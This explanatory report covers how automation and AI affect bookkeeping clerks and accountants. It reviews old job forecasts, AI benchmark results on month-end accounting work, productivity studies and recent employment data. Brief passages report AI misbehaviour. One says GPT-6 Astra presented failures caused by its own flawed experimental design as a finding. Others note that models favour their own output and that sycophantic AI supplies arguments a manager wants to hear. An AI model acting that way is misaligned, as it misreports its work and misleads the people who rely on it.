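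The score of 0.94 is the program's estimate of the chance that accounting belongs with the automatable jobs. It doesn't mean that 94 percent of accountants will lose their jobs, or that computers can do 94 percent of the work. Frey and Osborne asked what computers could technically do within an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and demand.

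It is too early to call the scores wrong, but they have not done much to distinguish these two occupations. Clerks and accountants got almost the same score, although the number of clerks had been falling for about 25 years while the number of accountants had grown. Neither job has collapsed since 2013. The household survey shows almost as many full-time clerks in 2022 as in 2014, and about 18 percent fewer accountants shortly after the pandemic than five years earlier. The new occupation codes introduced in 2020 make both comparisons uncertain.

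### Checking lists of threatened jobs

Michael Handel's 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested a wider set of claims. Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI, and compared their growth with the Bureau's own projections. Neither bookkeeping clerks nor accountants were on the list, but it included several jobs in finance:

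| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | +2.9% | −9.7% |
| Loan officers | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Personal financial advisors | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| All listed occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

As a group, the supposedly threatened occupations grew slightly faster than other jobs. The Bureau's projection for the group was almost exactly right, but only because large errors for individual occupations, including programmers and tax preparers, canceled out.

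Tax preparation also shows how much the apparent effect of software on jobs depends on the year chosen. In February, at the height of the tax season, the industry had 163,000 jobs in 2001, 238,000 in 2009 and 167,000 in 2019. Tax software was on general sale throughout. It would have seemed harmless to employment in 2009, but by 2019 it was a plausible cause of a 30 percent fall. Handel doubts that accountants face the same risk, because tax returns are only part of their work.

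Handel also calculated that occupations losing at least a quarter of their jobs per decade between 1999 and 2018 had accounted for only 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. In the employer survey, the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by about 7 percent a decade from 2000 to 2020, too slowly to put them in this group. In the household survey, the number of full-time clerks fell by about 24 percent a decade, close to the 25 percent threshold.

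The review is good evidence against a general collapse before 2019. It is less convincing about later years, for which Handel relied on the Bureau's projections to 2029. Like many readers, Handel at one point wrongly treats Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would vanish.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, brought the comparison up to 2024. They matched Frey and Osborne's scores with a newer measure from Microsoft researchers, who had used 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot to rate how well AI could help with each occupation's work. The newer study had listed the 40 occupations with the highest ratings and the 40 with the lowest, and 70 of these 80 had a Frey and Osborne score. Average employment changed as follows between 2019 and 2024:

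| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% |
| Low | 16 | +8% |

Low-risk jobs did best, as expected from the scores, but a few small occupations can change the averages a lot because every occupation counts equally. The high-risk group includes fashion models, whose number rose by 131 percent. Without them, the group's average is about −6 percent, the same as for moderate risk. In slides from the Chicago Fed, where Broady and Dunson work, the low-risk group has three more occupations and its average is 2 percent instead of 8 percent. One of the three is physician assistants, whose number supposedly fell by 79 percent. That figure almost certainly comes from matching them with surgical assistants, a different job.

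Clerks and accountants are missing here too, because their AI ratings were neither among the highest nor among the lowest. The nearest occupations are brokerage clerks and management analysts. The number of brokerage clerks, who had a risk score of 0.98, fell by 16 percent. The number of management analysts, who had a score of 0.13, rose by 26 percent, even though their job was among those where AI was most useful.

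Total employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations with the highest AI ratings and fell by about 1 percent in those with the lowest. Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure scores are not direct forecasts of job loss. Their data support that conclusion but provide little evidence about the effects of generative AI, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022 and the pandemic disrupted employment during the period they studied.

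### How the forecasts compare

The table sets the forecasts for the two occupations beside the closest available results, which come from household surveys:

| Forecast | Horizon | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, clerks | 1982–1995 | +17% | About −9% from 1983 |
| Leontief and Duchin, clerical group including bookkeepers | 1982–1995 | +2% | About −9% for clerks from 1983 |
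| Roessner, clerks in banking and insurance | 1980–2000 | About −35% | −14% for all clerks, 1983–1999 |
| Frey and Osborne, clerks | Perhaps 10–20 years from 2013 | Score of 0.98, no job forecast | About −1% for full-time clerks, 2014–2022 |
| Frey and Osborne, accountants | Perhaps 10–20 years from 2013 | Score of 0.94, no job forecast | About −18% in the five years to shortly after the pandemic |

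The pessimists tended to assume that people would no longer be paid for work a machine could do. Roessner's team allowed for a growing workload, but many readers of Frey and Osborne treated the scores as forecasts of job losses. Personal financial advisors are a counterexample. Automated advice has existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of human advisors rose by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Handel suggests that cheap software may have reached people who could never have afforded an advisor, and so took little work from human advisors.

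Demand does not always make up for automation. The Bureau expected a growing economy to need more bookkeeping clerks, but the number of clerks didn't rise as the economy grew.

Timing has been the hardest thing to forecast. Roessner's team expected software that could write itself by 1998. Something like it arrived more than 25 years late. Broady and colleagues cite a 2026 announcement by Spotify that most of its developers now only review AI-written code. Older technologies can also keep removing jobs long after people stop writing about them. Between 1999 and 2018, employers cut two-thirds of their data entry jobs and four-fifths of their typing jobs, which Handel attributes largely to the continuing effects of personal computers and digital records. Hunt and Hunt wanted forecasters to look no more than about ten years ahead. That limit avoids speculation about distant inventions, but forecasts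 that followed it would have missed most of the decline in bookkeeping clerks.

All these results for clerks and accountants come from technologies that automated only part of the work. Hunt and Hunt thought a variety of skills was a kind of job insurance, because a machine that took over one skill would leave the rest. This doesn't protect workers if a machine can take over nearly all their skills. Automatic switching and computerized directories took over nearly all the skills of telephone operators, whose number fell from 50,820 in 1999 to 5,160 in 2018.

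## What generative AI can do in accounting work

By late 2026, AI systems could attempt almost every routine step in keeping a company's books, from reading a supplier's bill to explaining why freight costs rose. They usually got most of a task right but rarely all of it, so someone who understood the books still had to check the result. Accountants who used earlier versions of these tools spent less time on data entry and closed the month's books sooner, though it isn't clear how much of the difference the tools caused.

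### One month-end close

At the end of each month, a firm completes and corrects its records and prepares its statements, a routine accountants call the close. Suppose the paint wholesaler is closing a month that ends on a Wednesday.

The clerk first enters the remaining bills and payments. Before 2022, accounting packages already imported bank transactions and sorted them by fixed rules, so that every payment to the electric company, for example, went to utilities. Companies also entered data and reconciled accounts with what CFO Dive calls robotic process automation, scripts that repeat a person's clicks and keystrokes. But a bill from a new supplier usually needed a person. AI software can now read the bill, suggest an account and attach a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the suggestion is to be right.

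Suppose a bank statement shows a deposit of $1,470 from a hardware shop. Older software looks for an invoice of $1,470 and finds none. An AI system can propose that the shop paid two invoices, for $500 and $1,000, less a 2 percent discount for paying early. The arithmetic fits, but someone who knows the customer has to decide whether the shop was entitled to the discount.

Accountants also record accruals, which are entries for costs that the firm has run up but not yet paid. The wholesaler pays its staff $5,000 every Friday for a five-day week, so on Wednesday night it owes them three days' wages, or $3,000. A fixed rule can calculate that. It is harder to estimate what the firm owes a trucking company that has made deliveries but not sent a bill. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps using other software, can search the delivery notes and past bills and draft an entry.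 *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogs such agents for large companies, including ones for accruals, depreciation and differences between companies in the same group. The catalog shows what developers are trying to automate but not how well the agents work.

| Step | Software before 2022 | What AI adds | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
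| Recording bills and payments | Imports bank data, applies fixed rules | Reads unfamiliar documents, suggests accounts | Doubtful items |
| Reconciling | Matches equal amounts | Proposes matches for combined or partial payments | Unexplained differences |
| Depreciation | Calculates and posts it | Little | How long the truck will last |
| Accruals | Repeats regular entries | Looks for missing bills, drafts estimates | The amount to record |
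| Comparing with the budget | Calculates the differences | Drafts explanations | Whether an explanation is true |
| Statements | Produces them from the ledger | Drafts comments | Whether to release the figures |

The wholesaler's owner or accountant approves the final figures. At a public company, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the quarterly and annual reports, and an outside auditor signs an opinion on the annual accounts. AI can draft any of these documents but can't take legal responsibility for them. An opinion piece in Accounting Today asks where future signatories will get their judgment if young accountants only ever supervise AI. It gives no data, but junior accountants have traditionally learned the trade by doing these reconciliations and accruals.

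### What accountants gained

The most detailed evidence from real offices comes from a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2026. Working with a company that sells AI-based accounting software, they analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. They also surveyed 277 accountants, nearly all of whom used the company's software. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length.

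The accountants reported on three consecutive workweeks, including the clients they served, their billable hours and how they divided their time. About a tenth used AI in their daily routine and another tenth had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The main differences between AI users and other accountants were:

| Measure | Difference for AI users |
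|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | +55% |
| Billable hours | +21% |
| Share of time spent on data entry (extensive users) | −8.5 percentage points |
| Time to close the month's books | −7.5 days |
| Number of accounts used to classify transactions | +12% |

The figure for billable hours comes from the Journal of Accountancy. Users spent more of their time on communicating with clients and checking quality.

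The time savings are much too small to explain the 55 percent increase in clients per week. Saving 8.5 percent would cut 40 hours of work to about 36.6, which leaves room for about 9 percent more clients. CFO Brew also reports that AI users did not have significantly more unique clients overall. They probably worked for about the same number of clients but dealt with each one in more weeks. For example, an accountant with 20 clients could produce the increase by working for 15 or 16 of them in a typical week instead of ten. Clients may have received better service, or accountants may just have split the same work into smaller pieces.

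The faster close is impressive but easy to exaggerate. The average accountant took two weeks plus 7.6 days to close the books, so saving 7.5 days cuts the total by about 35 percent. The working paper described AI users as closing their books almost immediately after the month ended, which leaves out the two weeks. MIT Sloan quotes a later wording, in which they finish in about two weeks.

The increase in the number of accounts measures detail, not accuracy. Splitting the wholesaler's "office costs" into postage and stationery makes its records more informative only if the postage bills go under postage.

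Firms also chose for themselves whether to use AI. A well-organized firm may adopt new software early and also close its books quickly for other reasons. Choi and Xie acknowledged this problem when they registered the study as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), so they planned an experiment in which a coin flip would decide who got AI. In a pilot, the accountants with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is better evidence that AI caused the improvement, but only for one fairly simple task.

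Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6 percent more for categorizing transactions but 3 percent less for accruals, and they gained more from it overall. Choi and Xie think experienced accountants are better at interpreting the AI's confidence scores and step in when a score is low. They may also prefer to hand over simple sorting and keep estimates such as accruals, where mistakes are harder to spot.

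### Tests of month-end work

AI models could pass accounting exams by 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 85.1 percent on four professional certification exams. But an exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, while an accountant has to find them in many files that may contradict each other.

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce that situation. They work for Mercor, which builds tests for AI developers, and Ramp, which sells finance software. With 42 accounting experts, they invented ten companies, each at the end of a month. Each company has an accounting system and, on average, 73 spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. The experts planted errors and contradictions in the files and wrote 160 tasks. A typical task requires information from seven or eight files, and the model has to work out which ones.

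Each task has a list of about 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer gives a particular total. Another AI model grades the final answer against the list and ignores how the first model got there. These were the best scores in July 2026, as the average share of criteria met:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling two sources and explaining the differences | 61 | 59.4% |
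| Posting transactions, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% |
| Comparing results with a budget or an earlier period | 28 | 57.2% |
| Preparing schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% |

Claude Fable 5 led overall with 56.4 percent. Newer models do somewhat better: in late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.8 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 at 61.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9. The margins of error are about four points, so the top two are effectively tied.

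The results look much worse without partial credit. In July, nine models each tried all 160 tasks eight times. The best model gave a fully correct answer at least once on 21.5 percent of the tasks, and no model got more than 2.6 percent of them right all eight times. On 93 tasks, no model ever gave a fully correct answer.

One of the practice tasks was to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs that it paid on behalf of clients and would later recover. Such payments belong on the balance sheet as money owed to the firm. A model called Muse Spark 1.1 found that the list of these payments and the matching ledger account both had a balance of zero, and it made the old bookkeeping mistake of treating matching totals as proof that the ledger needed no correction. The firm had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as expenses when they belonged in that account. The model had retrieved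 the bills but never opened the document with the rules for recovering the cost.

These scores probably understate how well AI handles everyday bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly. The models also couldn't ask a colleague questions, as any accountant would. But the test leaves out tax, auditing and foreign currencies, which may be harder. Accuracy can also be expensive. With a limit of $50 per task, Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average, more than an hour's pay for a typical bookkeeping clerk, while Muse Spark scored within four points of it for $5.25.

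### Building and repairing spreadsheets

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests whether AI can build and correct large financial spreadsheets. Its 321 tasks come from real company reports and similar data. On average, a workbook has about 12 worksheets and the model has to change nearly 600 cells. In the debugging tasks, experts inserted errors such as wrong references and double counting, and the model has to find them without being told their type or location.

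The test has two main scores. One is the share of the cells needing changes that end up with the right value. The other is the share of tasks in which every cell in the finished workbook is right, so a model that repairs one formula and damages another fails. The best model in the June paper was Claude Opus 4.6:

| Task | Cells right | Tasks completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 92% | 53% |
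| Building a financial model | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50% | 12% |

With a small group of charting tasks, for which partial credit counts, its overall score was 34.9 percent.

An all-or-nothing score can be misleading for a large workbook. The average financial model required changes to 1,165 cells. If each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 31 percent of the time. But in the financial models Opus 4.6 got wrong, an average of about 16 percent of the cells were wrong. Those errors may have come from only a few separate mistakes, since one bad formula spoils every cell that depends on it.

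The newest models in the paper are from early 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. Two models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, scored 48.0 percent and 61.8 percent on APEX-Accounting. The low score for finding errors is still striking, because debugging was the weakest category for seven of the eight models in the paper.

### From a high score to usable work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is research and graphic design, not accounting. The results are useful here because Epoch graded the work by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected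 the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

Newer models did better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a company choosing between them by benchmark scores would have missed this large difference.

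AI work that fails the standard can still save time. If a reconciliation takes a clerk two hours, and checking and correcting an AI's version takes 90 minutes, the firm saves half an hour. But the firm would have done better without the AI if finding its mistakes takes two and a half hours. The benefit can jump once a model is reliable enough that nobody needs to check every line. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

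### How AI errors differ from wrong formulas

A wrong formula repeats its error until somebody corrects it, and one correction fixes it permanently. If someone calculates the wholesaler's accrued wages by dividing the weekly payroll by seven days instead of five, the spreadsheet will give $2,143 instead of $3,000 every time a month ends on a Wednesday. An AI system may divide by five one month and by seven the next. If it has a 90 percent chance of getting the close right each month, and the months are independent, it has a 28 percent chance (0.9^12) of getting all twelve right. One successful test therefore proves much less about an AI system than about a formula.

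Running the same task twice can reveal some mistakes, because if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. But matching answers can both be wrong. In APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole business.

AI can also produce a convincing reason for a wrong number. The wholesaler's wages are $857 too low in the faulty version, and a model asked to explain the difference from the budget might write that staff worked less overtime. Similarly, at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment with a limit so tight that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In an accounting task, Fable 5 made a mistake that a formula can't make when it mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor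 had restricted.

Small error rates add up over the steps of a long task, as they do over the formulas in a large spreadsheet. But a cell that refers to B3 always uses the value in B3, whereas models sometimes calculate the right figure and then don't use it. This happened in seven of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues classified. Most of the 74 were failures of reasoning, and none came from misusing the software, so better connections to accounting programs would probably not prevent these failures.

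Firms can avoid some of this variation by having the AI write a formula instead of calculating the answer itself. Once somebody has checked the formula, it works the same way every month. Formulas carry the ordinary risk of spreadsheet errors, but accountants know how to look for those.

### AI as a checker, and people checking AI

Unlike a spreadsheet, an AI system can check other people's work, and it seems to be very good at this when it is given specific criteria. To test the AI grader for APEX-Accounting, three experts judged 1,687 criteria, and the grader, which was given the same criteria, agreed with the majority 97.1 percent of the time. But in the debugging tasks of SpreadsheetBench 2, where models had to find the errors themselves, the best one fully repaired only 12 percent of the workbooks.

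Auditors could benefit even from narrow checks. They often examine a sample because reading every document takes too long. If 1 percent of a company's account statements are wrong, a random sample of 25 has only a 22 percent chance of including a wrong one. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that reads every statement and extracts details such as the balance and the minimum payment. It made almost no mistakes in the fields tested. But its average confidence score was only 0.78, so an auditor who reviewed everything below 0.8 would have spent a lot of time checking correct figures.

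Letting an AI review its own work is riskier. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. In a poll at a conference of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, the most common use of AI was research on accounting and auditing questions. The AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) warns about sycophancy, AI's tendency to agree with the user. A manager who hopes to record a sale this month instead of next may get a well-written argument for doing so.

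People still do much of the checking. *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?* cites a finding from Sage, an accounting software company, that almost half of finance staff spend more than 15 hours a week reviewing AI output. That is more than four times the hours that Choi and Xie's extensive users saved on data entry. The two figures describe different people, and Sage has products to sell, but they suggest that review can easily use up the time AI saves.

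A firm can check less of its software's work if the software flags doubtful answers. *AI explained*, a primer from CPA.com, says purely generative AI books no more than about 70 percent of transactions correctly. Accountants then have to review every transaction, because they don't know which ones are wrong. The primer recommends predictive AI, which learns from past bookings, reaches 95 percent accuracy or more, and gives each transaction a confidence score. The 70 percent figure may not hold for the latest models, but confidence scores would still help accountants decide which transactions to check.

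Confidence scores help only if people act on them. Stanford GSB reports that junior staff in Choi and Xie's study were more likely to accept the AI's answers even when the software had marked them as uncertain. Suppose the software books 1,000 transactions, gets 50 wrong and flags 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. An experienced accountant who corrects the flagged mistakes leaves ten errors in the books, while a junior who accepts every suggestion leaves all 50.

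## Accounting jobs since 2022

The number of accountants has barely changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while clerical jobs, including bookkeeping, have been shrinking. AI may have caused part of this decline, but the decline also followed a burst of pandemic hiring and a sharp rise in interest rates. Employers could have made most of the cuts by not replacing people who left, so the cuts have probably hurt people looking for a first job more than experienced staff.

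### Counts of accountants and analysts

Office Blues' *Accountants and Auditors Salary*, a web page that republishes federal pay data, lists 1,449,500 accountants in the employer survey of May 2025, released in 2026. That is 1 percent more than the 1,435,770 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted two years before, apparently in the May 2023 round. The standard error of the earlier figure alone is 0.4 percent, so the rise could be sampling noise.

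Household data show more accountants and a longer decline. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* lists 1,927,085 in 2014 and 1,714,965 in 2024, an 11 percent fall over the decade that the page mislabels as the average change per year. Much of the decline probably happened before ChatGPT, because the monthly household survey already showed only about 1.6 million accountants soon after the pandemic.

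The industry that sells accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services looks healthier. CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* (2026) reported in January that the industry had a record 1,163,600 jobs, 1.2 percent more than a year before. But offices of certified public accountants had added only 1,700 jobs over the year, or 0.3 percent. The industry total includes receptionists and programmers, and it leaves out most accountants, since only 23 percent of them worked in the industry in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*.

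CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* gives a breakdown for accounting firms. The 2021 figures here are worked out from the changes it reports:

| Accounting firms | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 1,003,270 | 1,091,370 | +8.8% |
| Accountants | 326,570 | 330,500 | +1.2% |
| Average pay, all jobs | $76,660 | $93,230 | +21.6% |
| Average pay, accountants | $86,650 | $96,270 | +11.1% |

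Fewer than one in twenty of the added jobs went to accountants. The firms grew mostly in areas such as sales, technology, project management and data science. Software may have let the same number of accountants serve more clients, or the firms may have moved further into consulting. Some of the change probably comes from relabeling jobs, since the number of chief executives in the industry supposedly rose by 58 percent in four years.

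Recent data on analysts is scarcer and mixed. The household survey shows 8 percent fewer full-time management analysts in 2025 than in 2024. But one year's change in a sample survey is weak evidence, and employers' reports show that the wider group that includes management analysts is still growing.

### The fall in clerical jobs

In August 2026, the labor economist Gad Levanon published the most detailed analysis of the new employer survey. He compared job growth in 2015–2019 with growth in 2023–2025, leaving out the pandemic years. He also tried to remove the effect of overall job growth or decline in the industries that employ each occupation. For example, if retail employment falls by 3 percent and the number of clerks in retail falls by 5 percent, only about 2 percentage points of the decline in clerks are specific to that occupation.

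The table gives some of the results in percent per year, after this adjustment and relative to the average job:

| Occupation or group | 2015–2019 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Office supervisors | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Business operations specialists, including management analysts | +4.3 | +3.1 |
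| Operations specialties managers, including financial managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |

Levanon reports that bookkeeping clerks, like customer service representatives, went from growth to decline. Adjusting for industry only changed the decline in clerical work as a whole from 5.0 percent to 4.8 percent, so clerical jobs were not disappearing simply because the industries that employ clerks were shrinking.

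The reversal is less certain for bookkeeping clerks than for the others. In the household survey, the number of full-time clerks fell by a fifth between 2014 and 2019, whereas Levanon reports that the occupation grew in those years. If the household survey is right, the recent losses continue an earlier decline.

Levanon thinks the jobs that shrank were the most "codifiable" ones, meaning those an employer can reduce to a process that can be specified and checked. A records clerk has little left to do once software takes over the codifiable tasks, while a manager still has to persuade people and answer for the results. This fits the fall in the number of computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, and the rise in the number of software developers.

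The theory fits secretaries less well. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already removed their codifiable tasks, but concedes that he came up with this explanation after seeing the numbers. Because the theory can explain both a fall and a rise in the number of clerical workers, it needs to be tested on new data. Levanon makes a prediction that could be tested this way: the clerical decline will deepen, and pressure will reach junior analysts, among others.

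### Causes other than AI

A commenter on Levanon's analysis objected that companies had hired too many office staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut back anyway. The jump in full-time clerks between 2019 and 2022 somewhat supports this, unless it came mostly from the new occupational codes. Levanon's analysis leaves out the pandemic years, so it misses the hiring that companies may later have reversed.

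Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and people took out fewer loans. Levanon therefore attributes the falls in lending jobs at least partly to higher rates. His adjustment removes the effect of a slump that hits everyone in finance equally, but a bank that makes fewer loans may need fewer people to process them but just as many lawyers.

Offshoring is harder to rule out. If the paint wholesaler replaces its bookkeeping clerk with a contractor in Manila, its next survey form shows one fewer clerk, as it would if software had replaced the clerk. Levanon accepts that offshoring, cheaper labor or a new job title could produce the same figures, and that his method can't show that the break coincided with the arrival of generative AI.

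He still calls his estimates a minimum for the effect of technology, partly because the survey pools three years of answers. The 2023–2025 figures include little data from 2025 and none from 2026, when companies adopted AI faster. But this delay also makes AI a less likely cause of the losses already in the data, because the figures mostly cover a time when AI systems were much worse at accounting work than the ones that still failed most month-end tasks in 2026. Ordinary accounting software was already widespread and could have affected jobs earlier.

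### Whether accountants are scarce

A shortage of accountants could keep employment flat even if employers wanted to hire more. The number of accounting graduates reached a 20-year low in 2023–24, according to the *Accountant Salary Guide 2026* from Careery, a career website. ChatGPT is very unlikely to be the reason, because most of those graduates had chosen their subject before it came out. The cost of qualifying may have put some students off, since a license has traditionally required 150 semester hours of college, 30 more than an ordinary four-year degree.

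Careery also claims that the shortage is pushing salaries up. The official medians do not show accountants pulling ahead:

| Median annual pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | $49,210 | $50,670 | +3.0% |
| Accountants | $81,680 | $83,680 | +2.4% |
| Budget analysts | $87,930 | $91,640 | +4.2% |
| Financial analysts | $101,910 | $103,570 | +1.6% |
| Management analysts | $101,190 | $101,860 | +0.7% |
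| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

Accountants' pay rose slightly less than the national median. That comparison covers only one year, and pooling survey answers can blur a recent change. But between 2021 and 2025, accountants' average pay at accounting firms rose only half as fast as the average for all staff. It also rose more slowly than consumer prices, which went up by about 19 percent. Having fewer low-paid newcomers should by itself have raised the accountants' average.

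Friedman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the 2010s and concluded that weak demand was holding accounting graduates back. Demand and supply have probably both weakened since then. That would explain why employers complain that they can't find accountants but don't raise pay enough to attract more.

Retirement will reduce the supply of accountants further, but by less than talk of an aging profession suggests. Bramwell (2026) cites a Sam's List study that found 8.4% of U.S. accountants and auditors are 65 or older. By Data USA's count, that is about 144,000 people, compared with about 210,000 accountants aged 25 to 29.

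### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, covers the years from 2025 to 2035. The projected changes for the jobs discussed here are:

| Occupation | 2025 | 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −6% |
| Accountants | about 1.6 million | about 1.7 million | +5% |
| Financial analysts | 443,100 | 475,100 | +7% |
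| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

The figures for analysts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts*. Data USA relays projected growth of 4.98 percent for accountants and 3.48 percent for all jobs, which matches the new release. The job levels in the table are approximate because they start from the previous edition's figure of 1,579,800 jobs in 2024.

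The Bureau expects clerks to do less data entry and more analysis and advice, and it said much the same of accountants in the previous edition. Yet it expects software to reduce the number of clerks but not the overall demand for accountants. It attributes the continued demand to economic growth, international business and complicated tax rules. These reasons are reasonable, though economic growth did not stop clerks' jobs from declining after 2000.

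All the projections assume that technology and productivity will advance at their historical pace. For clerks, the projected loss of 6 percent in a decade is close to the 7 percent per decade that employers reported from 2000 to 2020. In the household survey, the number of full-time clerks fell faster, by 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. If all clerk jobs declined at that rate, only about 1.17 million would remain in 2035.

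A general speedup in technology would not change the projected number of jobs, because the Bureau also assumes full employment. If AI let workers in every industry produce 10 percent more, the Bureau's method would project 10 percent more total output and the same employment. Jobs would shift between industries only if some gained more than others, and the Bureau has no data to estimate those differences. It acknowledges that if technology advanced much faster than in the past, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

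The projections partly account for AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automation tools, including AI, to contribute to a loss of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs by 2035. It also adjusts its projections for individual occupations when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. Most of these adjustments are in computing, creative work, law and business administration, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Some only extend or remove adjustments from earlier years.

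State forecasts provide little independent confirmation of the national projections, because states use those projections as an input to their own. NC Commerce's *UNC Accounting Graduate Pathways*, for example, forecasts that North Carolina will gain 3,181 accounting positions between 2024 and 2034.

### The new exposure categories

Along with the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a rating of how exposed each occupation is to AI. The rating combines five outside measures, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three are theoretical: one is based on whether AI applications relate to the abilities a job needs, and two are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two use records of requests that people and programs sent to Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

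The five measures use different scales, so the Bureau converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took each occupation's median rank on the three theoretical measures and its median rank on the two usage measures. For example, an occupation that ranks above 70, 85 and 90 percent of the others on the theoretical measures, and above 60 and 80 percent on the usage measures, has medians of 85 and 70. A clustering program then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories, from low to very high.

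A category therefore shows only how an occupation compares with others. If AI became twice as useful in every job, no occupation would change category. The theoretical measures also assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023. None of the five measures accounts for whether one task that AI can't do would delay the rest of the job. The categories do not distinguish between AI that does a clerk's work and AI that helps an accountant do more. The Bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, pay or adoption.

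Levanon tested two of the theoretical measures of exposure against job growth in 29 white-collar groups. If exposure led to job losses, the correlation would be clearly negative. It was +0.28 for one measure and +0.05 for the other. With only 29 groups, even +0.28 could easily be due to chance.

Levanon concludes that these "rulers are broken" and that studies using them may miss real job losses. His evidence shows that the scores predict employment badly, but that doesn't prove they are wrong about which tasks AI could affect, which is what they were designed to measure.

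### Fewer openings for newcomers

A fairly small fall in employment can mean a large fall in hiring. The Bureau expects about 144,100 openings for clerks each year, all of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. Since it also projects an average loss of about 8,600 jobs a year, it implies that roughly 153,000 clerks will leave annually. This table shows how many newcomers employers would take on in the first year at different rates of decline, if the same number left and nobody lost a job:

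| Annual change in clerk jobs | Newcomers hired |
|---|---|
| None | 153,000 |
| −0.6%, the official projection | 144,000 |
| −2.7%, the pace for full-time clerks in 2000–2019 | 111,000 |
| −5% | 76,000 |

Even a 5 percent decline would not require layoffs on average, but it would halve the number of openings. Some firms would still lay people off, because departures don't always happen where employers want to cut. Employment totals can't show how many clerks left by choice.

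Such a decline is easier to manage because many bookkeeping clerks are already old enough to retire. *More accountants working past retirement age* (Cohn, 2026) reports that nearly one in seven is 65 or older, and nearly one in four in some metropolitan areas. The census counts about 1.17 million clerks, so around 165,000 are 65 or older, almost twice the number of jobs the Bureau expects to disappear by 2035.

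People starting out have more reason to worry. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement", and slower hiring could open such a gap without mass layoffs. The figure averages many occupations, so the gap could be larger or smaller for young accountants. In 2024 there were still almost as many accountants aged 25 to 29 as aged 30 to 34, but many of the younger group would have started work before ChatGPT existed.

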